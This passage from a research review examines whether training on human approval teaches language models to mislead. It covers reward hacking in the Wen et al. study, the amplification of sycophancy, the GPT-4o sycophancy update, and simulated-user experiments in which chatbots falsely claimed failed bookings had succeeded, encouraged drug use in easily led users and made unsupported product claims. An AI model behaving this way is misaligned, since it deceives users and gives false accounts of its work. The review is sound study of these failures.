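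Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Their model may have learned habits that raters responded to without planning to mislead anyone, or the detector may have measured the wrong signal.

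### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to extend the study with AI feedback instead of human feedback. Using the published code and the Arena reward, they reproduced the pattern on the reading task, where the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly.

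But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They then checked the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released and found that it answered B to 88.5% of the questions, which Wen and colleagues hadn't known.

Chandna and colleagues suspected that the model was guessing because it received too little of each story. The code cut each one to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so the researchers had to shorten many stories, but they could have kept over eight times as much.

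To estimate how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each story both in full and shortened. It classified 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories as having too little information to answer the question. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but with the full training stories it chose the correct answer 95% of the time.

A model that answered every answerable training question correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time (11.4% plus half of 88.6%). The original model scored about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, so it was close to guessing both times. Correctness had little room to rise, though the comparison model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness did improve on this task, presumably with the same shortened stories.

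The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. A reward model with these inputs can favor arguments only for sounding right, whether or not the story supports them.

The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues note that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read, but they would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. If the comparison model had the same limits, that is further evidence against this explanation, because raters still judged its programs accurately.

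### What happened with the full stories

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Arena-type reward after making three changes:

- Both the policy and the reward model received the whole story.
- Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama 2.
- The policy had to reason before it answered, and the reward model's instructions told it to trust only quotations that matched the story word for word.

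Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%.

Because the repaired run changed three things at once, they also ran a version with the new model and instructions in which, as before, the policy received a fragment of each story and the reward model received none of it. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement in the repaired run came from giving the models the full stories.

In this partly repaired version, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy, so they conclude that it disappeared. By this definition, the original pattern went away while both faults were still there, so the new model or the new instructions must have mattered too. This contradicts their claim elsewhere in the article that the two faults were the whole cause.

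The definition also leaves out much of what Wen and colleagues were studying, which was answers that win more approval without becoming more correct. A model whose accuracy stayed near chance could still learn to give such answers. Only human raters could show whether it had, and the re-examination didn't include any.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They tested only one of the three settings, and each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, which they say is clear in theory and has already had effects in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They question how often the incentive has this result when developers train on ratings from paid annotators in the usual way.

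### The reply

Another online version of Chandna and colleagues' re-examination includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend the shortened stories by saying that popular training software also cuts texts. They write that the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't.

The researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward models to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. They also deny setting out to produce deception. They never instructed the models that wrote the answers to mislead anyone, gave them no examples of it and didn't explicitly reward it. In their view, the effect on human readers was an unplanned result of flaws in the reward models.

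The point about intention seems fair. A developer can use a poor reward model without intending to mislead the public. But the original paper said the behavior arose from "standard, innocuous practices", whereas the reply calls the study a "model organism", a system built to show a problem so that researchers can examine it. Reward models designed to leave out the evidence fit the second description better.

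The claim about hurried raters is less convincing. A person with three minutes can look up a quotation or read the most relevant page, as the study's raters could, but a reward model without the story can do neither. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the judges also lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The programming reward is easier to defend as an imitation of raters because it predicted their verdicts well.

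### What the human study still shows

The faults affected how the models learned but not what the raters saw. Raters had the whole passage, an incentive to be right and no way of knowing which version of the model had written an answer. They still accepted 65% or 70% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 41% or 47% before training. A model can therefore become much more persuasive without becoming more accurate, even when raters have the evidence on the screen.

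In one respect, the faults make this result clearer. The model mostly gives the same letter, so little can change except its argument. The experiment therefore comes close to holding the answer fixed and varying only the argument, which the studies of voting on Arena never did.

It also shows that persuasiveness can carry over from a reward model to people. The reading policy was not trained on verdicts from the raters who later judged it. It learned to write arguments that scored well with a reward model that couldn't see the story, and the same arguments persuaded readers who could. Similarly, when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for writing wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept, contractors also became worse at spotting the errors. However, they asked for misleading solutions, and they describe the test with contractors as a pilot with possible design flaws.

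The human study supports part of the effect view by showing that a model can gain approval without improving its answers. The view also requires that training reward a model for doing so. The study shows only that this can happen when the reward model has no access to the evidence. It doesn't show whether ordinary training has the same effect or how large that effect would be. The repaired run suggests that a reward model with access to the relevant text pushes the policy toward correct answers.

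The faulty setup was more unusual for some questions than for others. If a user uploads a contract and asks about a clause, a normal reward model receives the contract as part of the prompt, and hiding it would be an obvious mistake. But if a user asks about an obscure disease, the reward model sees only the question and the answer, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier, which may be very little. The customers in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop were in the same position, because they couldn't see the products' features. The setup may therefore be a reasonable model of training on claims that nobody checks, even though it is a poor model of training on supplied documents.

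In the repaired run, 28% of the answers were still wrong after training, and nobody measured how convincing those were. A model's wrong answers can become more convincing even as it gives fewer of them.

If training in the repaired run had made wrong answers as convincing as the Arena reward did in the human study, the share of all answers that people wrongly accepted would have fallen from about 24% (51% × 46.7%) to about 20% (28% × 70.2%). Fewer people would have been misled overall, but a person who received a wrong answer would have been less likely to notice.

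### Later evidence

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the human study. Some papers still treat its result as settled. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites it as showing that models learn to defend incorrect answers with more convincing evidence.

The closest recent experiment, in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), used AI judges instead of people. Small models were trained to write solutions to mathematics problems that a judge would accept. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted 47% to 54% of the wrong answers, and the weaker ones accepted 76% to 99%. In one example, the strongest judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

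In 33 of the 42 training runs, the model had begun exploiting the judge, by the paper's measure, before its accuracy peaked. So the rise in accuracy that Chandna and colleagues observed doesn't rule out a rise in convincing errors. However, the judge was an AI, and many people would have caught the mistake in that sum.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared the wording of answers before and after RLHF. Training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language, including weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). On political questions, the increases ranged from about 4% for paltering to 10% for weasel words. These figures describe the answers and don't measure how many readers came to believe something false.

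Human ratings given in a hurry can still be useful. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) asked workers to compare answers to everyday requests in 30 to 60 seconds, then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on their choices. When the researchers let the model move far from its starting point, its answers improved quickly and then plateaued. A stronger penalty on such changes slowed the improvement. GPT-4o judged the quality of the answers, so the experiment didn't measure whether they misled people. Ye and colleagues think the answers were fairly easy to compare even under time pressure. If so, haste alone doesn't ruin a rating when the rater can see which answer is better.

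A new human study would also need several training runs. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained models on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of the same procedure with a small model, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The model falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures, and a larger model did so in 2% to 59%.

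The reward in those experiments neither encouraged nor discouraged admitting failure, which helps explain why the runs differed so much. A reward based on approval might push more consistently toward convincing answers. But Wen and colleagues appear to have tested only one trained model for each reward, so a second run could have produced a noticeably different false positive rate. A better test would give the policy and the reward model the full text, repeat the training several times, and ask people to judge the answers that were still wrong.

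## How optimization enlarges a small bias in approval

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think it can. Some of the model's possible answers agree with the user, and others correct the mistake. Researchers call agreement with a user's mistaken belief sycophancy, though the word can also cover flattery.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with the user, the rest correct the user, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 62% of the time. This bias does little harm by itself. If a rater chose between two random answers and the user saw only the winner, the share of agreeing answers would rise from 30% to about 35%. Training on such choices can raise that share much further, because the reward model scores agreement slightly higher every time and the policy can keep moving toward agreement.

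### When a trait becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when this happens. They start from the training goal given earlier, in which β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Let k = 1/β, so that a lower price means stronger optimization. For a given prompt, the best possible policy gives each answer the probability

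new probability = old probability × e^(k × score) / Z

where the score comes from the reward model and Z is the average of e^(k × score) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The theorem follows from this formula:

new frequency of a trait − old frequency = Cov(trait, e^(k × score)) / Z

"Trait" is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and e^(k × score) is the answer's weight. Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, which is positive when answers with the trait have a higher average weight than the others. Since Z is always positive, the trait becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. The trait can be any property of an answer, such as being long or sounding confident.

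To apply this to the example, assume that all agreeing answers have the same score and all correcting answers have another. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 62% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.5, so let corrections score 0 and agreement 0.5. At strength k = 2, an agreeing answer has a weight of e^1, or 2.72, and a correction has a weight of 1. The new share of agreeing answers is

(0.30 × 2.72) / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.54

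The theorem gives the same result. The covariance is 0.30 × 0.70 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36, and Z is 1.52, so the share rises by 24 percentage points. At strength 4, agreement has a weight of 7.39 and its share reaches 76%.

The same calculation for other preferences, again starting from 30%, gives these shares:

| How often raters prefer agreement | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
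| 38% | 14% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 52% | 33% | 37% | 49% |
| 56% | 41% | 53% | 83% |
| 62% | 54% | 76% | 98% |

Strength 10 corresponds to a β of 0.1, the value used earlier to illustrate the penalty. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so these figures aren't forecasts. But they show why knowing that a rating is usually about right isn't enough. Even if raters favor agreement only 52% of the time, strong optimization could raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to nearly half.

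Training produces fewer answers that agree with the user's mistake if the starting model rarely gives such answers. If only 1% of the starting model's answers agreed with the mistake, the share at strength 4 would be about 7% instead of 76%.

If scores vary within each group, instead of being equal as assumed so far, a few very high scores can decide the outcome because the weights grow so fast. Suppose agreeing answers still score 0.5 and most corrections score 0, but 5% of corrections are excellent and score 2. Agreement has the higher average score, and its share rises from 30% to 35% at strength 1. But its share falls to 24% at strength 2 and 2% at strength 4, because the excellent corrections outweigh everything else. A few very persuasive agreeing answers could have the opposite effect. The average gap therefore predicts the direction of change reliably only when optimization is weak.

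Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices exactly and there are unlimited comparisons, the average score gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. In that case, optimization enlarges a bias already in the ratings. With limited data, a reward model can also acquire preferences that its raters don't have, as the studies of length and formatting found.

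Optimization could also enlarge a bias unrelated to the user's beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing annotation work could change what raters reward, for instance by making them favor immediate emotional validation. Training could then enlarge any change that many raters shared. They propose to test this hypothesis but present no new data.

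A developer who can measure the gap can cancel it by penalizing agreement. In the example with equal scores, subtracting 0.5 points from every agreeing answer would keep the share at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible. But the developer needs a program that reliably detects agreement and must also know when the user is wrong, or the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

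### How often reward models favor agreement

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user asks a factual question and either offers a mistaken guess or objects to the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

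On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, agreeing answers had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Part of the gap in scores may reflect tone, which the researchers didn't control for. A model instructed to support the user probably sounds more encouraging.

They then tested whether the gap predicted the effect of optimization. As in the WebGPT experiment, the reward model picked the best of several answers, this time from a different model. On prompts where the reward model had favored agreement, selecting from more answers made agreement more common. On the other prompts, it made agreement less common and brought the answers closer to the truth.

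Approval can therefore work as the measurement view expects on most questions and still increase errors on a large minority. The overall effect depends on both the number and the size of the gaps. Shapira and colleagues also found that a public model agreed with mistaken users more often after RLHF than before.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how a bias grew during training. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model with a judge that rewarded the value and another copy with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately with users 0.34 percentage points more often than the copies trained on the opposites. The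 difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

In this experiment, the bias came from written instructions. The instructions for social harmony, which another AI had written without any mention of sycophancy, favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The effect was modest, although the researchers had picked the values to produce it, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment supports the claim that training enlarges a bias in the reward, but it doesn't show that people's ratings contain one.

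### Do human raters favor agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labeled each pair for 23 features, including truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. The 23 features together predicted 71.3% of choices in data they had set aside, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

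No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. An answer with a 6-point advantage would win 56% of the time, which is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 53% at strength 4 in the table above. But truthful answers also had an advantage, so an answer that agrees with a user's mistake gains from matching the user's belief and loses from being false. The net bias may therefore be small or may favor correction.

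That would help explain why optimization had mixed results. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these comparisons, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often, but Claude 2 repeated them more often during its reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training probably contributed.

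In another experiment, crowdworkers compared two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They hadn't stated the misconception themselves, so a wish to have their own words confirmed can't explain their errors. They also had no internet access, and the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts to be as convincing as possible. The effect view describes this situation. The reward model scored the agreeing reply higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time across the whole set.

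Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, and much of the preference for it turns out to be of this kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to judge how strongly answers in three datasets agreed with users and whether the users' claims were valid. The figures below are the chance that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

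| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | Visitors to the website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study people's differing values, annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. But if many users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn from raters' justified approval that agreement is good in general, and apply this to users who are wrong.

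Some sycophancy arises before models are trained on human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small models, from those that had only learned to continue text to the finished chatbots. Every model that had only learned to continue text already shifted toward an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when that person was a professor than when they were an unreliable stranger.

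The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objected came mostly from later training. It had already appeared after training on example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then made it less common in one family of models, while in another it became more common at each stage. These results are compatible with the theorem, which concerns only how RLHF changes the model it starts with, but they mean that a chatbot's sycophancy isn't by itself evidence of biased approval.

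### Rating answers to one's own questions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models learn more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Any rater may favor agreement because it seems kind to the user. A rater may also favor it because they share the user's belief, and this reason applies much more often when the rater is the user. A separate annotator who judges answers about muscle and fat, for example, may recognize a mistake that the user doesn't.

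Suppose, as an invented example, that people who hold a misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it do so 30% of the time. If 30% of annotators hold the misconception, annotators as a whole will choose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. If 30% of a model's answers agree with the misconception before training, optimizing at strength 2 on these annotators' ratings would reduce that share to about 22%. Optimizing equally strongly on ratings from users who hold the misconception would raise it to about 87%.

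Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture by giving the same answers to both groups. In the table above, Arena's visitors, who rate answers to their own prompts, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which is consistent with the conjecture. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, whereas among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. But the datasets contain different questions and answers from different models. Many of the crowdworkers had also chatted with the models themselves, so they weren't the independent annotators the conjecture describes.

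*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in thumbs ratings for Claude. It examined conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher proportion of thumbs up than conversations in general, whatever the subject. This finding depends on the conversations being classified correctly, and it covers only people who chose to leave a rating. It also doesn't show that the risky behavior caused the approval.

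Users do have one advantage as raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that a company can monitor the annotators it hires, but that these annotators may not know the subjects users ask about. A programmer who runs the suggested code is better able to tell whether it solved the problem than an annotator who only reads it. The conjecture is most worrying when the user already has a belief about the question and no easy way to test it.

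### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o with this problem on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI believes that the thumbs ratings it added to the reward, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The theorem depends on the gap in the combined reward. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 points higher than agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 1 point higher. The combined reward will favor correction if users' ratings have less than a third of the weight, and agreement if they have more. Near that threshold, a small change in the weights can reverse the direction of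 training.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company released it. None of the company's checks before release tested for sycophancy. The same bias in users' approval could therefore have affected both the training and the trial that should have caught the problem.

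The episode is real-world evidence for the effect view, since users approved of behavior that the company itself judged harmful. It is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognized the problem, so people's reactions had some value as a warning.

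OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model over several rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Language models played the users because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on vulnerable people to see what it learns.

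In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of hidden error messages, and here a model learned the behavior through training. When the researchers used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

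In another setting, which imitated therapy, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

The theorem helps explain this because it applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt shows that the user is easily led, harmful encouragement can score higher and become more common in response to that prompt, even as the same training makes it rarer for other prompts. An average over all users would hide the change, because even if the chatbot encouraged every gameable user, only 2% of its conversations would be affected. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the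 original.

The simulations don't show how many real users would reward such answers, because Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to approve of harmful ones. The experiment tested what the chatbot would learn from that approval, and the researchers had expected its earlier safety training to limit the effect more than it did.

Ratings from paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way than users' ratings. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what wins approval from annotators in general. Ratings from annotators who chat with the model first are somewhat easier to exploit, because their messages reveal things about them. Even without information about individual annotators, a model can learn to exploit errors that most raters share.

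## Whether readers still approve once they see what followed

If ratings measure the quality of advice with some random error, learning how the advice worked out should raise some ratings and lower others, leaving the average about the same. If training has instead favored answers that create high expectations, the average should fall once people see the results.

### Ratings after a simulated purchase

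Liang and colleagues first tested this in the simulated shop described earlier, where only the chatbot can see the products' features. Small open models played the chatbot, and a larger one, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customers. Each customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided whether to buy, and said which store's service it preferred. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. In one version, the customer judged the service only from the conversations, while in the other it first learned whether the product it had bought had the feature it needed.

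Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but reduced their benefit. With one model, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 (4.9 out of 5), while the average benefit fell to −0.71. Since the worst outcome, buying an unsuitable product, counts as −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought one. When the same model was trained on hindsight ratings, the average rating was only 0.41 (3.8 out of 5), but the average benefit was 0.18. Immediate ratings had the same effect in two more simulations, in which the chatbot recommended restaurants and online courses.

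Unlike an immediate rating, a hindsight rating depends partly on whether the television really has 8K resolution, which the chatbot's answer can't change. For this reason, the simulated outcomes don't need to be perfect. The average benefit was still 0.12 when the small model that played the chatbot also simulated the outcomes, though less accurately.

However, hindsight doesn't correct errors that readers never discover. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer would find that the racks adjusted and have no reason to complain. By the researchers' formula, the benefit was 770/950, or 0.81, whereas the cheaper model would have scored 1.

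No people gave ratings in these simulations. As a check, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios, and the majority chose the same store as the simulated customer every time. But ten scenarios are too few to show that the model is a reliable substitute for people. A model that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios in about 5% of such checks.

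### Two hundred human shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people and gave each a shopping task that required a product with a particular feature. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy, and then they rated the service. After that, only buyers learned whether their product had the required feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

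| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The near-equal first ratings matter more than the fall from 3.74 to 2.65. A fall alone would show that customers had been too optimistic. If they had been equally optimistic about every chatbot, a developer could still have used their ratings to pick the better one. But the chatbots differed in actual benefit by about 0.8 standard deviations, while their first ratings differed by about 0.05, in favor of the worse one. A company that tried both on its users and compared satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served them better.

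With about 100 people per chatbot, the margin of error on the difference in first ratings is about 0.28 points, so a larger study might find a small preference for either chatbot. But the true difference in first ratings is unlikely to be as large as the one-point gap in the second ratings.

The better chatbot also serves as a control for the second rating. Its average rating hardly changed, so being asked again or learning the facts doesn't by itself make people rate more harshly.

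Immediate ratings were sometimes informative. Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, those who gave higher first ratings tended to benefit more. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between first ratings and benefit for the other chatbot. This fits a modest version of the measurement view, in which approval can indicate quality when answers are honest. But a developer can't rely on approval to indicate quality if the way they train the model may destroy that relationship.

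The chatbots had learned from an AI model's ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that training on people's ratings would have produced the same behavior. This matters less for the first ratings in the table, which came from people. The researchers also deliberately hid product features that a real shopper could often look up, and they simulated the outcomes. Participants hadn't chosen the requirement, and they learned the result from a message within a few minutes. Living with the wrong television might have made them angrier or, after a few weeks, indifferent to its resolution.

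### More false claims, more top ratings

*Machine Bullshit*, by several of the same researchers, examined what these chatbots had learned to say. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the chatbot's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, the data showed that it lacked the feature, and in the third, the data didn't show whether it had the feature. The table shows how often a Llama 3 chatbot claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training on immediate ratings.

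| What the chatbot's data showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so the data supported about 73% of the chatbot's positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards.

Training doesn't seem to have erased the model's information about the products. When the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about them, the probabilities it gave to the answers had changed much less than its claims to customers. Training had mainly weakened the connection between those probabilities and the claims.

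The rise in perfect ratings mentioned earlier was 48%. In the shopping scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric (fluent language without substance) by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. Paltering is the hardest of these to catch because every statement is true. For example, an assistant can mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks.

The researchers also estimated how much each kind of language reduced the benefit to customers. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, on the same scale as above. Unverified claims were associated with a loss of a little over 0.5 both times. Empty rhetoric made no significant difference, so some of the language that training added may have been harmless.

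The categories are hard to apply, though. An AI judge assigned the labels. When people labeled answers, they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, and the judge matched the majority's label 70% to 90% of the time. The counts of false claims are more reliable because they come from checking what the chatbot said about a feature against what its data showed.

### Advice that changes the adviser's judge

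A customer can discover that they bought the wrong television, but a mistake is harder to discover when an answer changes the judgment the person would use to evaluate it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied this with advice about personal conflicts. In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an online forum, where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the forum.

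In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and told the other to treat them as the opposite. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, in which 801 people read replies they believed came from either an AI or another person.

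The table shows how people who received the supportive replies differed from those who received the critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, AI or human source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Believing that the reply came from an AI made people trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence.

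This result supports the effect view more directly than the shopping study does, because the reply changed both the person's opinion and the standard they used to rate it. Someone who has become convinced that they were right will think well of an adviser who said so. Participants described the supportive chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

The experiments have no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from support and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have deserved the support. Cheng and colleagues also measured what participants intended to do, not what they later did. At the end of the live-chat experiment, they told participants that the chatbot's stance had been part of the experiment. They could easily have asked for a second rating then to find out whether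 participants still approved.

### When people don't reward more agreement

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary chatbot as well as more extreme ones. They made four versions of one OpenAI model by giving it different instructions, then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. They told the most independent version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept wrong answers, its final answers were correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic.

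Yet people were less satisfied with the independent version than with the ordinary one (3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less (3.73 versus 4.26). They changed their minds at similar rates with every version. In a separate study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions either.

This is the opposite of the shopping study, where ratings were equal but results differed. However, policy opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, and the accuracy figures come from other questions. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone more than its independence.

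The two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that more sycophancy can even lower ratings. They gave about 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or deciding how much to share with a stranger. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one or had no conversation before making a final decision.

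The ordinary chatbot was biased toward the user, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, its advice brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The chatbot seems to have supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to drive people further apart.

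The more sycophantic chatbot did less to bring people together, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. They preferred the chatbot that did more to make people reconsider, as the measurement view would predict.

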